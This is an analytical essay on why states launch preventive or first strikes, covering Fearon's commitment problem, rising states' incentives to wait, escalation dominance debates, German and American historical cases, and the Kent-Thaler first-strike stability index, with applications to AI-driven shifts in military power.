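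The expense of preserving deterrence can become a motive for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the expense of staying ready to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict on the United States. He feared that this expense, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Powell used the letter to show that a state might attack without any shift in power, because one war looked cheaper than arming indefinitely. Eisenhower did not attack, but leaders in an open-ended AI arms race could face the same choice.

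### Could AI shift power fast enough?

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applied Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments usually keep agreements partly because other countries would punish cheating by withdrawing trade or military cooperation. Delaney argued that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need to fear this punishment, so its earlier promises would not bind it. Its rivals might therefore see a strong case for war before it gained that advantage. Delaney calls such a war pre-emptive, but it would be preventive under the definitions used here.

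Delaney estimated a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question put the chance under 10 per cent, because it would be hard to use AI to remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A declining state's choice between war and peace could depend on which estimate it believes. In the earlier illustration, with a war that costs 2, suppose that within a year the rival will either gain a decisive advantage, which leaves the declining state with nothing, or gain no advantage. Attacking is then better than waiting if the chance of a decisive advantage is above one in six. Delaney's figure is well above that level and the reader's is below it.

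Both figures assume that the rival succeeds in building superintelligence. If it has a one in five chance of doing so in the coming year, and a 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage afterwards, the overall chance is only 10 per cent, and waiting looks better than attacking. The danger of an attack would rise sharply as a rival seemed to come within months of success. Another of Delaney's readers doubted that governments would notice such a moment, expecting even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product and its military uses to spread gradually, much as computers did.

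The power shift in Fearon's model also happens by itself, whereas a government chooses to build up its AI. If rivals could see the build-up and would go to war over it, the government might hold back. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the classic commitment problem therefore cannot explain preventive war unless one side is unsure what the other is building. Their main example is Iraq in 2003, which the United States invaded over a nuclear programme that did not exist. Their argument is reassuring about large projects that rivals can see, but much less so about software, which is easier to hide.

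### How fast AI research is speeding up

AI that improves itself would be the fastest route to such a shift. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop in which better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, which then produce better AI. The loop could become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power. In the paper's basic model, this can happen only if each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent; otherwise the acceleration dies out.

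Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. Since companies released coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little help, the gain per point has been about 9 per cent. This suggests that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they also found that the gain has been rising.

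The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation from engineers' reported gains. Two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate might therefore do little to reassure a cautious government.

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that can write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent. The article also shows code output per person reaching eight times its earlier level. These figures are Anthropic's own measurements, and code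 is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

### From better AI to military power

Faster AI research would not shift the military balance at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy, and warn that narrow capabilities could advance quickly without the broad ones. Military power requires more than broad capabilities. A better drone design has little effect on a war until factories have built the drones in the thousands, crews have learned to use them and commanders have changed their plans.

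Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 shows that a shift in power can take years and still surprise outsiders. Fearon notes that most European observers expected Russia to win, and that Japanese leaders knew far more about what their army could do after a decade of reform, training and investment. China has also built up its power slowly. Fearon (2026), in *What explains increasing risk of military conflict*, lists China's "massive" military build-up as part of the return of conflict between major powers. AI would add to a shift that China has already begun by building ships and missiles.

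Some military uses of AI could arrive much faster. A state could copy a new cyber weapon or planning system across its forces within days, and a software update might improve drones it already owns. These are the most likely sources of a sudden shift in the balance, though a state would still need to find weaknesses in its rival's networks and trust the new software enough to rely on it in war.

Delay alone postpones the motive for preventive war but does not remove it. If a state knows that its chance of winning will drop from 0.60 to 0.50 in a single step four years from now, it has no reason to attack this year. But in the last year before the drop, it faces the same choice as in the first row of the table. Slow procurement helps mainly because new equipment tends to arrive in batches, which spreads the drop over several years and lets the rising state keep the peace through a series of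 smaller concessions. It also gives the declining state time to copy what its rival is building, so the drop may turn out smaller than either side expected.

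## Why a rising state may wait until it is dominant

In Fearon's model, only the declining state decides when to fight. But a rising state that wants something its rival holds, such as a province or a sea lane, also has to choose whether to use force now or later. Waiting improves its odds of winning but also gives the rival a chance to attack first.

### What another year is worth

Suppose the rising state makes this choice once a year. Attacking this year is worth *W₁* to it, and attacking next year is worth *W₂*. A year of peace brings it *s*. The chance that the rival attacks first during that year is *h*, and such an attack would leave the rising state with *L*. With *d* again as the discount factor, the rising state should wait if:

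*s* + *d* × [(1 − *h*) × *W₂* + *h* × *L*] > *W₁*

The contest in the earlier illustration can also be analyzed from the rising state's side. Victory is worth 10, war subtracts 2 from the payoff, and *d* is 0.9. The rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 this year to 0.5 next year, as its rival's falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Attacking now is then worth 2 (0.4 × 10 − 2), and attacking next year is worth 3. In this example, the rising state gets 0.4 from a year of peace and nothing if the rival strikes first.

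If the chance of being attacked is 0.1, waiting is worth 2.83 (0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3), and the rising state waits. If the chance is 0.5, waiting is worth only 1.75, so the state attacks, even though its odds would have been better a year later. The break-even chance is about 0.41. A rising state that attacks because it might be attacked while it waits is close to preempting.

If its odds keep improving by ten points a year and the chance of being attacked stays at 0.1, the rising state will wait a long time:

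| Chance of winning now | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting a year, then attacking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.83 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.64 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.45 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 5 | 5.26 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6.07 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 7 | 6.88 | Attack |

Each year of waiting improves the odds by the same amount, but the state has more to lose from delay as its prospects grow. In this example, the state attacks only when it is almost sure to win. If its odds stop improving sooner, it also stops waiting sooner. If they stop at 0.5, attacking is then worth 3 and waiting is worth 2.83.

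The rising state's own conduct affects most of these numbers. In the earlier illustration, a ten-point fall within a year was enough to make the declining state attack, so a state that rises that fast cannot count on a risk of only 0.1. It may be able to reduce the risk by making concessions. If giving up its whole 0.4 for the year kept the risk at 0.1, waiting would still be worth 2.43, more than attacking at once. It can also prepare to withstand a first strike. If fortified borders and dispersed aircraft raised *L* from 0 to 1, waiting would be worth 2.2 even with a risk of 0.5, and the state would no longer need to strike first.

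### Why dominance need not end in war

When one side grows much stronger, the other often makes concessions. The table leaves this out by holding the benefit of peace at 0.4 a year. At even odds, war is worth only 3 to the declining state, so it would accept 0.3 of each year's prize and leave 0.7 to its rival. With *s* at 0.7, waiting is worth 3.13 to the rising state even if its odds have stopped improving, while attacking is still worth 3, so the rising state keeps the peace. Once the rising state's chance of winning reaches 0.9, the declining state would lose more by fighting than by handing over everything.

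Britain's retreat before the United States in Central America is a rough example of a rising state gaining by waiting. An 1850 treaty barred both countries from sole control of any canal across the isthmus. In 1901 Britain, which was fighting in South Africa and worried about the German navy, agreed to let the Americans build and run a canal alone, so the United States did not need to fight for it.

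Threats against much weaker states often fail, as Todd Sechser noted in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A state strong enough to enforce one demand can easily make another and cannot credibly promise not to (the commitment problem again), so its target may resist early to discourage further demands. The dominant state may also want something its rival will never concede, such as the end of the rival's government. Or it may expect its lead to be short, and so value a victory more than concessions the rival can later take back.

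### Hiding strength while rising

A rising state is safer if its rival does not notice the rise. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built Germany's battle fleet from the late 1890s, expected it to pass through a "danger zone" in which it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to resist. German officials feared a repeat of 1807, when the British bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Bernhard von Bülow, the foreign minister, compared Germany to a caterpillar that had to be careful until it became a butterfly. But battleships are hard to hide, and Britain responded by building more of them than Germany did.

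A rising state most needs to hide how fast it is growing. It is safest if it looks already strong and unlikely to get much stronger. If it also hides its present strength, rivals may think they could attack it with few losses.

Secrecy also weakens the rising state's bargaining position, since a rival makes no concessions to strength it has not seen. Branislav Slantchev studied this choice in *Feigning Weakness* (2010), using the example of China's entry into the Korean War. In October 1950 Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River by night and hid in the hills. An open crossing might have persuaded the American commanders to halt their advance towards the border. Hiding gave up that chance but allowed the Chinese to ambush the advancing forces. A state that intends to fight therefore has more reason to hide its strength than one that intends to bargain, which has to reveal it at some point.

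### Escalation dominance and its critics

Herman Kahn's escalation ladder gives one idea of what a state would be waiting for. According to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson, the ladder starts with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. After six thresholds, it ends in "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. In *On Escalation*, Kahn treated the climb as a series of choices and thought nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident.

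Herman Kahn defined escalation dominance more modestly than many later writers, as a marked advantage in one region of the escalation ladder. This advantage depended partly on what each side expected to happen on other rungs, and on each side's means of moving the conflict there. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, for instance, Soviet troops could have won a conventional fight around the city, but the United States had a much larger nuclear force and could threaten to escalate to that level. A rising state that dominates only part of the ladder has to worry about the same kind of threat, which gives it a reason to wait until it could win on every rung.

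Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), doubted that crises between nuclear powers depend on who would win at each level of escalation. He compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, even if he is the weaker climber, because neither can be sure of keeping his footing. A state that is losing a conventional war can likewise raise the risk of a nuclear war that neither side wants. The outcome then depends on how much of that risk each government will bear. Kahn agreed at least in part. According to a review of his book in the New York Review of Books, he too defined escalation as a "competition in risk-taking".

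Robert Jervis extended the objection in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). If both sides can retaliate after any attack, a state with the advantage at a given level of escalation may still hold back for fear of where the fighting will lead, and a state without it may still stand firm. Escalation dominance would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to get its way. This objection is hard to answer when both sides have second-strike capability, but it is much weaker when the opponent has no nuclear weapons.

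The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of states in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted. Borrowing from Schelling, he argues that a side that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. They found that threats by states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats by states without them.

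Kroenig included crises in which the stronger side only wanted to keep what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann looked at demands for change. Their result bears more directly on deferral, because a state that waits in order to extract concessions later will be demanding change. Kroenig's sample is also small, and each crisis appears in it at least twice, once from each side. Together the studies suggest that a larger arsenal may help a state stand firm, but they give little reason to expect that it will win a rising state the concessions it waited for.

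### Germany's request for eighteen months

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned several admirals and his army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, to the palace in Berlin. War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia seemed close and might bring in Russia. The German ambassador in London had just reported that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. One of the admirals, Georg von Müller, described the discussion in a diary entry, *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. Moltke considered war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz said the navy would prefer to delay a major war by a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

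The two men disagreed about timing because they were considering different balances of power. Germany expected its position at sea to improve as it added submarines and finished widening the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea for its largest battleships. It expected its position on land to decline. Theories that classify a whole country as rising or declining overlook this kind of disagreement, in which one armed service has reason to wait while another has reason to fight soon.

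Historians dispute whether the meeting settled anything. DW's *Historians Split on German WWI Role* describes how Fritz Fischer used it in the 1960s to argue that Germany had unleashed a preventive war. John Röhl, who discovered the evidence for the meeting, defended a similar view in Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among four scholars. He argued that those present postponed war until Germany had carried out a large army bill and finished the canal, and that the same leaders put a "carefully-laid" plan into effect in the summer of 1914. Röhl also showed that the editor of Müller's published diary had falsified the passage that led many historians to dismiss the meeting. Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no result, but he was complaining that Moltke had not pressed for an ultimatum to Russia or France.

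Thomas Otte replied that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had missed the meeting and mocked it afterwards, and that Germany made no systematic preparations for war in the following months. Germany also did not coordinate a plan with Austria-Hungary, even during the crisis of July 1914. Otte thought Germany's leaders miscalculated that summer because they had no plan. Röhl answered that Bethmann had himself been urging the Kaiser since early November 1912 to support Austria-Hungary in a major war.

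The dates fit Röhl's argument, since the eighteen months ended in June 1914, when the widened canal opened. But Germany did not choose the date of the assassination in Sarajevo, and a government with no plan might also have thought that summer a good time to fight. Mulligan (2016) observes in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* that every consensus about the war's causes has been short-lived.

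Jack Levy, another of the four scholars in the Cambridge University Press discussion, described how Germany's rivals used the extra time. The German army bill of 1913 led France to lengthen military service and Russia to start a programme to enlarge its army by 40 per cent by 1917. German leaders thought that by then they could no longer be confident of winning a war on two fronts. When the German war ministry refused for lack of money to expand the army further, Moltke concluded that war was the only option. Germany had waited, but its rivals' response had left its prospects on land no better. In the timing formula, *W₂* depends on how much the rival arms as well as on the rising state's own plans.

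### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. American officials knew that they would lose the monopoly, but intelligence analysts thought it would most likely end in 1953. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, although a temporary lead should tempt a state to use it.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, but its dominance was limited. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948, and had sent most of its wartime army home. Soviet troops could probably have overrun much of western Europe, so the Soviet Union had the advantage on the lower rungs of Kahn's ladder even though the United States was dominant at the top. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon reviewed a plan to drop atomic bombs on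 seventy Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

The monopoly brought few visible concessions either. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, but he came home without an agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union helped communist parties take control across eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain. Bombers of this type had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones sent to Britain were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin continued the blockade for almost another year and probably ended it mainly because the Western airlift had succeeded.

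Moral objections also restrained Washington. Some officers and public figures called openly for preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea. NSC 68, the government's main strategy paper of April 1950, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubted that it would force the Soviet Union to give in. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that after the monopoly ended, officials went on considering how to exploit America's nuclear lead into the early 1950s, when its stockpile was far larger. The monopoly is weak evidence that a state with a complete and usable lead would hold back, because the United States never had such a lead.

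### AI and dominance below the nuclear level

Even if fear of retaliation rules out victory in a nuclear war, a rising state might still hope to win every smaller conflict. Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely, because neither side would expect them to turn nuclear. A state that expected AI to give it conventional superiority would then have a reason to put off those wars until the technology was ready.

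The RAND study of four military contests gives limited encouragement to a rising state waiting to become dominant. Burdette and colleagues expect cheap uncrewed systems to improve the position of large forces against small, sophisticated ones. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they illustrate this with the Lanchester square law, an equation from the First World War in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Under this law, 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, have a strength of 810,000 (9 × 300²), while 950 drones have a strength of 902,500 and win with about 300 left. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every other, which is seldom true in a real battle, but the advantage of numbers is large. A state might therefore need factories as much as better software to become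 dominant, and rivals can usually see factories being built.

AI would help militaries hide their own forces as well as find an enemy's. ScienceBlog describes what the study calls "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. Even a superintelligent system could not analyse information it did not have. In the long run, AI could also make networks more resilient to cyber attack, partly by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. Burdette and colleagues therefore advise the United States not to count on an "unassailable" first-mover advantage, and the same advice would apply to China.

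*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025), an essay for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Germany's plan for beating France in 1940 was a gamble, and Germany could have lost an army if the French and British had worked out the plan sooner. AGI might find the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. Speed has limits too. In Ukraine both sides have countered drones with jamming and even netting, and an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing the machines it lost.

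Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armed forces and less advanced ones, so dominance over weaker countries is easier to imagine than dominance over a great power. But even a dominant state may not be able to make a weaker country obey. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026 involved more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in response, and at least eight American aircraft were destroyed or damaged. In June the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its aims.

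Cyber operations might be an exception. Weisiger thinks AGI could not reliably reach systems that are not connected to outside networks. But Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that AI could relieve the shortage of human experts, which has been the main limit on the strategic effect of cyber attacks. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, considers the first mover's advantage in this field significant but perishable. A state with a perishable lead has no reason to wait and may attack before the lead disappears. If its chance of winning is 0.6 this year and will be 0.5 next year, attacking now is worth 4 and waiting is worth only 2.83.

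These assessments mostly cover AI applied to familiar kinds of war, with less on AI that speeds up weapons research. Such AI might produce several advances before a rival could counter the first. A rising state that chose to wait would most plausibly do so because of this possibility, and it could wait even if its expectations were mistaken. Weisiger accepts that pursuing military AI could be destabilising if leaders believe exaggerated claims about what it will do for them.

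### Telling deferral from peaceful intent

A state that is putting off war and a state that wants none can look the same for decades. Both avoid quarrels, trade with their rivals and talk about peace. Foreign governments heard Hitler's speeches about peace for years. In November 1938 he told a private gathering of German editors that circumstances had forced him to speak of almost nothing else, because this was the only way to give the country the armaments it needed.

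China's long restraint is harder to interpret. From about 1990 its foreign policy followed a maxim associated with Deng Xiaoping, *tao guang yang hui*. American writers often translate it as "hide your capabilities and bide your time", while Chinese officials prefer something closer to "keep a low profile". In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi argued that Chinese leaders tied this restraint to their estimate of American power and relaxed it as that estimate fell after the 2008 financial crisis. A deferring state would behave this way, but a country that wanted only to develop in peace might also have become more assertive once it had more interests to protect and less to fear.

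The timing formula suggests why a rival can learn little about a rising state's intentions from small concessions. In the first illustration, waiting was worth 2.83 to the rising state and attacking was worth 2, so it would give up as much as 0.83 to keep the peace for a year. A rival that receives a smaller concession cannot tell from it whether the rising state is friendly or plans to attack next year.

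A rising state's acceptance of limits on its future power is better evidence of its intentions. If a treaty held its chance of winning at 0.4, waiting would be worth only 2.02, so a state planning a later war would lose most of what it hoped to gain by delay. A peaceful state would lose less, and might gain if the treaty reassured its rival. Permanent border settlements and forces suited only to defence are useful signs for the same reason. But refusing such a limit proves little, since a peaceful state may believe it needs the extra strength to protect itself.

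Even a promise backed by real sacrifice is evidence only of the intentions of the government that makes it. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and it scrapped ships to comply. The government that signed was probably sincere. But naval officers who resented the ratio later gained influence in Tokyo, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

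## How first-strike stability is measured

The timing formula for a rising state takes the chance of a rival's attack as given. Nuclear strategists in the 1950s tried to work out what causes that chance and how large it can grow before a government strikes first.

### Vulnerable forces and mutual fear

In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter directed RAND research on strategic air power, which found that American bombers at overseas bases were so exposed that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most of them on the ground. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he listed the hurdles a force must clear to strike second. The country must be able to afford the force in peacetime, and enough of it must survive the attack. Leaders must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The surviving bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy targets that may be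 sheltered. Losses compound at each stage, so if half of 100 bombers survive, four-fifths of those receive the order, four-fifths of those reach enemy territory and half of those get past the defences, only 16 are left to attack their targets.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how such weakness affects each side's expectations. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether these fears could reinforce each other through a "multiplier" effect even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament.

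### The cost-ratio threshold

Suppose that striking first would cost a state *C₁*, most of it from the rival's retaliation, and that suffering the rival's first strike would cost *C₂*. Waiting costs nothing unless the rival attacks, and the government puts the chance of that at *p*. Striking then costs *C₁* for certain, while waiting costs *p* × *C₂* on average. The government strikes if:

*p* > *C₁*/*C₂*

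With costs of 80 and 100, the threshold is 0.8, so the government would have to be nearly sure that an attack was coming. If better targeting lets it destroy more of the rival's missiles, retaliation hurts less and *C₁* might fall to 30. The threshold is then 0.3, although the rival has done nothing and its intentions are the same as before. Machine learning could in principle bring such an improvement by helping to track mobile missiles and submarines, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

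With the same costs, both sides will wait if each is sure the other will wait, and both will strike if each is sure the other will strike. The threshold is how likely a side can think an attack is before it prefers to strike first.

Each side can also estimate the other's threshold, which adds to its fear of attack. Suppose a government sees a 0.2 chance that its rival has already decided to attack. Its own threshold is 0.3, so it would wait. But it knows that the rival's threshold is also 0.3, and it thinks there is a one in six chance that an undecided rival is frightened enough to strike. Its estimate of the total danger is then about 0.33 (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6), and it strikes. If both thresholds were 0.8, an undecided rival would be much less likely to be frightened enough to strike. If that chance were one in fifty, the total would be only about 0.22, far below either threshold.

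The rival can make the same calculation, which gives it another reason for fear. In Schelling's simplest model, two rational players either both have enough reason to strike or both hold back, so fear does not build up gradually. It does grow gradually when each side relies on a warning system that sometimes gives false alarms, because each then has to allow for the other's mistakes.

### Counting the survivors

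To estimate *C₁* and *C₂*, analysts simulate an exchange of nuclear strikes and count what is left. American officials were already doing this in *Stability* (1958), a government paper that used a mathematical model of surprise and retaliatory attacks between missile forces to judge proposals for arms inspection.

Such calculations can contradict ordinary ideas about disarmament. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) supposed that a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy needs about 200 to reduce them to 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs 800, and if it has 800, the enemy needs 2,400. A treaty with a low limit on both sides could therefore make a disarming strike easier, because a small amount of cheating would give the attacker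 enough missiles.

Schelling's example gives each missile one warhead. From the 1970s both superpowers deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If each missile has one warhead, the attacker uses its whole force to destroy 80 missiles, and its victim still has 20. If each missile has ten, the attacker fires only ten missiles to destroy the same 80. It then has 900 warheads left and its victim has 200. This is why the US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review favoured a single warhead on each land-based missile, "reducing the incentives for either side to strike first". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the review used the words "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times without defining them.

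### The Kent-Thaler index

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler built on their 1988 calculus to present a method for evaluating nuclear forces. Kent disliked complicated models. His memoir, which RAND published in 2008, includes the rule of analysis that "even generals must be able to understand it".

Calculating the index that grew out of this work takes four steps. First, an analyst simulates the exchange twice, once with each side striking first, and counts the warheads that would land on each country. Second, the analyst converts warheads into damage, with each extra warhead adding less than the one before. Third, the analyst calculates each side's costs, which include the damage to its own country and, with a smaller weight, the damage it fails to do to its enemy. Canavan derived formulas of this kind for missiles with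 several warheads in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*. Finally, the analyst divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of suffering a first strike, and multiplies the two ratios together. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and an index near 0 means the temptation to strike first is very strong.

Suppose that 500 warheads destroy 63 per cent of what a country values and that the next 500 destroy 63 per cent of the remainder. Suppose also that each side counts undamaged enemy assets a quarter as heavily as damage at home. If both sides keep 100 ten-warhead missiles in silos, as in the example above, the attacker lands 900 warheads and does 83 per cent damage, while the retaliation does 33 per cent. A side's loss is 37 if it strikes first (33 + a quarter of 17) and 100 if it is struck first (83 + a quarter of 67). Each side's ratio is therefore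 0.37, and the index is 0.14.

| Forces on each side | Cost of striking first | Cost of suffering a first strike | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads, all in silos | 37 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 500 warheads, all in silos | 28 | 80 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 warheads, half on submarines | 74 | 93 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 500 warheads, half on submarines | 55 | 75 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 warheads, half on submarines, with defences that stop 300 | 52 | 86 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

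The first four rows agree with what Kent and colleagues concluded about American and Soviet forces in 1988. They found no undue instability, but warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it. How each side based its weapons mattered more, so they wanted any cuts to come with safer basing. In the table, halving two exposed forces makes a war less destructive but slightly increases the temptation to start one.

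The last row shows how missile defence can make striking first more attractive. A defence that can stop 300 warheads stops a far larger share of a weakened retaliation than of a full first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability, though they thought stability was robust at the time. A thin defence against accidental launches or a small nuclear power might do no harm, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large to qualify. They added that any move to a world dominated by defences would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers, which missile defences do not stop.

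Kent advised analysts to show how their answers change with their assumptions, and the index here changes a great deal. If it took only 100 warheads to destroy 63 per cent of what a country values, the index in the first row would be 0.70, because even a weakened retaliation would be ruinous. The index in the second row would be about 0.35, so cutting exposed forces would look much more dangerous than it does in the table. Multiplying the ratios also hides differences between the two sides. Two ratios of 0.6 give the same index as ratios of 1 and 0.36, although in the second case only one side has any reason to strike first.

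### What the index leaves out

An analyst calculates the index from one set of figures for accuracy and survival, but each government acts on its own estimates. In the 1970s the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, and other experts argued that new Soviet missiles proved Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability. In 1976 an outside panel known as "Team B" took the same view, and its report influenced official intelligence. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) argues from Soviet records that the threat to American silos was not real. Estimates can be very far from the facts, and such errors change the index. If each warhead in the first row had a 40 per cent rather than an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the index would be 0.66.

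Surviving warheads are useless if nobody can order their launch, which was one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. If an attack on headquarters and communications kept the order from reaching half of the surviving warheads in the third row, the index would drop from 0.63 to 0.24, even though the attacker had destroyed no additional missiles.

The index also leaves out the reason for the conflict. Canavan, in *Games with Estimation of Non-Damage Objectives*, objected that studies of first-strike stability omit the objective that motivates a conflict and how each side probes to learn how much the other wants it. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, doubted that leaders would decide by calculation. He thought desperation and fatalism were more likely to drive the decision. A leader convinced that war is inevitable has in effect set *p*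 at 1, and will then strike whenever going first is any less bad than going second.

The stronger of two unequal powers may strike first because it can disarm the weaker, while the weaker may strike first because it fears being disarmed. Glasser, in *Nuclear pre-emption and crisis stability, 1985-1990*, pointed out that a crisis can contain more than one type of incentive to strike first, and *Multipolar nuclear stability* (1998) distinguished incentives to strike from incentives to preempt.

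*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) extended the method to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. A third power can discourage an attack, because the attacker would use up weapons it needs to deter that power. It can also encourage an attack by joining the attacker. In the illustration, a country that could land 600 warheads in retaliation would do 70 per cent damage to one enemy, but only 45 per cent to each of two.

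This has become a practical matter for the United States, which expects to face both Russia and China as major nuclear rivals by 2030. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. In a study for US Strategic Command, the research firm NSI (2021) described scholarship on deterring two or more peers as still emerging and found no agreed name for the situation.

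### Stability in a crisis and stability over years

The simple threshold assumes that peace costs nothing. If a government expects peace to cost it *K*, because it will have to give way in the crisis or will be weaker afterwards, it strikes when:

*p* > (*C₁* − *K*)/(*C₂* − *K*)

If *C₁* is 30 and *C₂* is 100, a peace that costs 20 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.125. If the peace costs more than 30, the government strikes even when it is certain that the rival will not. Its motive is purely preventive, so reassurance about the rival's immediate plans would not remove it.

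A balance can therefore be stable in a crisis and still give one side a reason for preventive war. Some Americans called for preventive war during the US nuclear monopoly, when there was no Soviet nuclear strike to preempt. A declining country could also start a preventive war when both sides have secure submarines, if it thinks a limited conventional attack would not bring nuclear retaliation. The index does not measure this risk because it covers only nuclear first strikes.

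First-strike instability can also exist without a motive for preventive war. If two countries have equal forces in exposed silos and neither force is growing, neither country has a reason to fight this year instead of next. But in a crisis, each would have to worry that the other was about to fire.

Davis proposed judging stability by the chance that no first strike occurs over a long period. That chance depends on the forces, how often crises happen and how they end. Suppose that when forces are vulnerable to a first strike, each crisis carries a 10 per cent chance of war, but only one crisis occurs in twenty years. When forces are less vulnerable, each crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of war, but one occurs every year. Over the twenty years, the chance of war is 10 per cent in the first case and about 18 per cent in the second.

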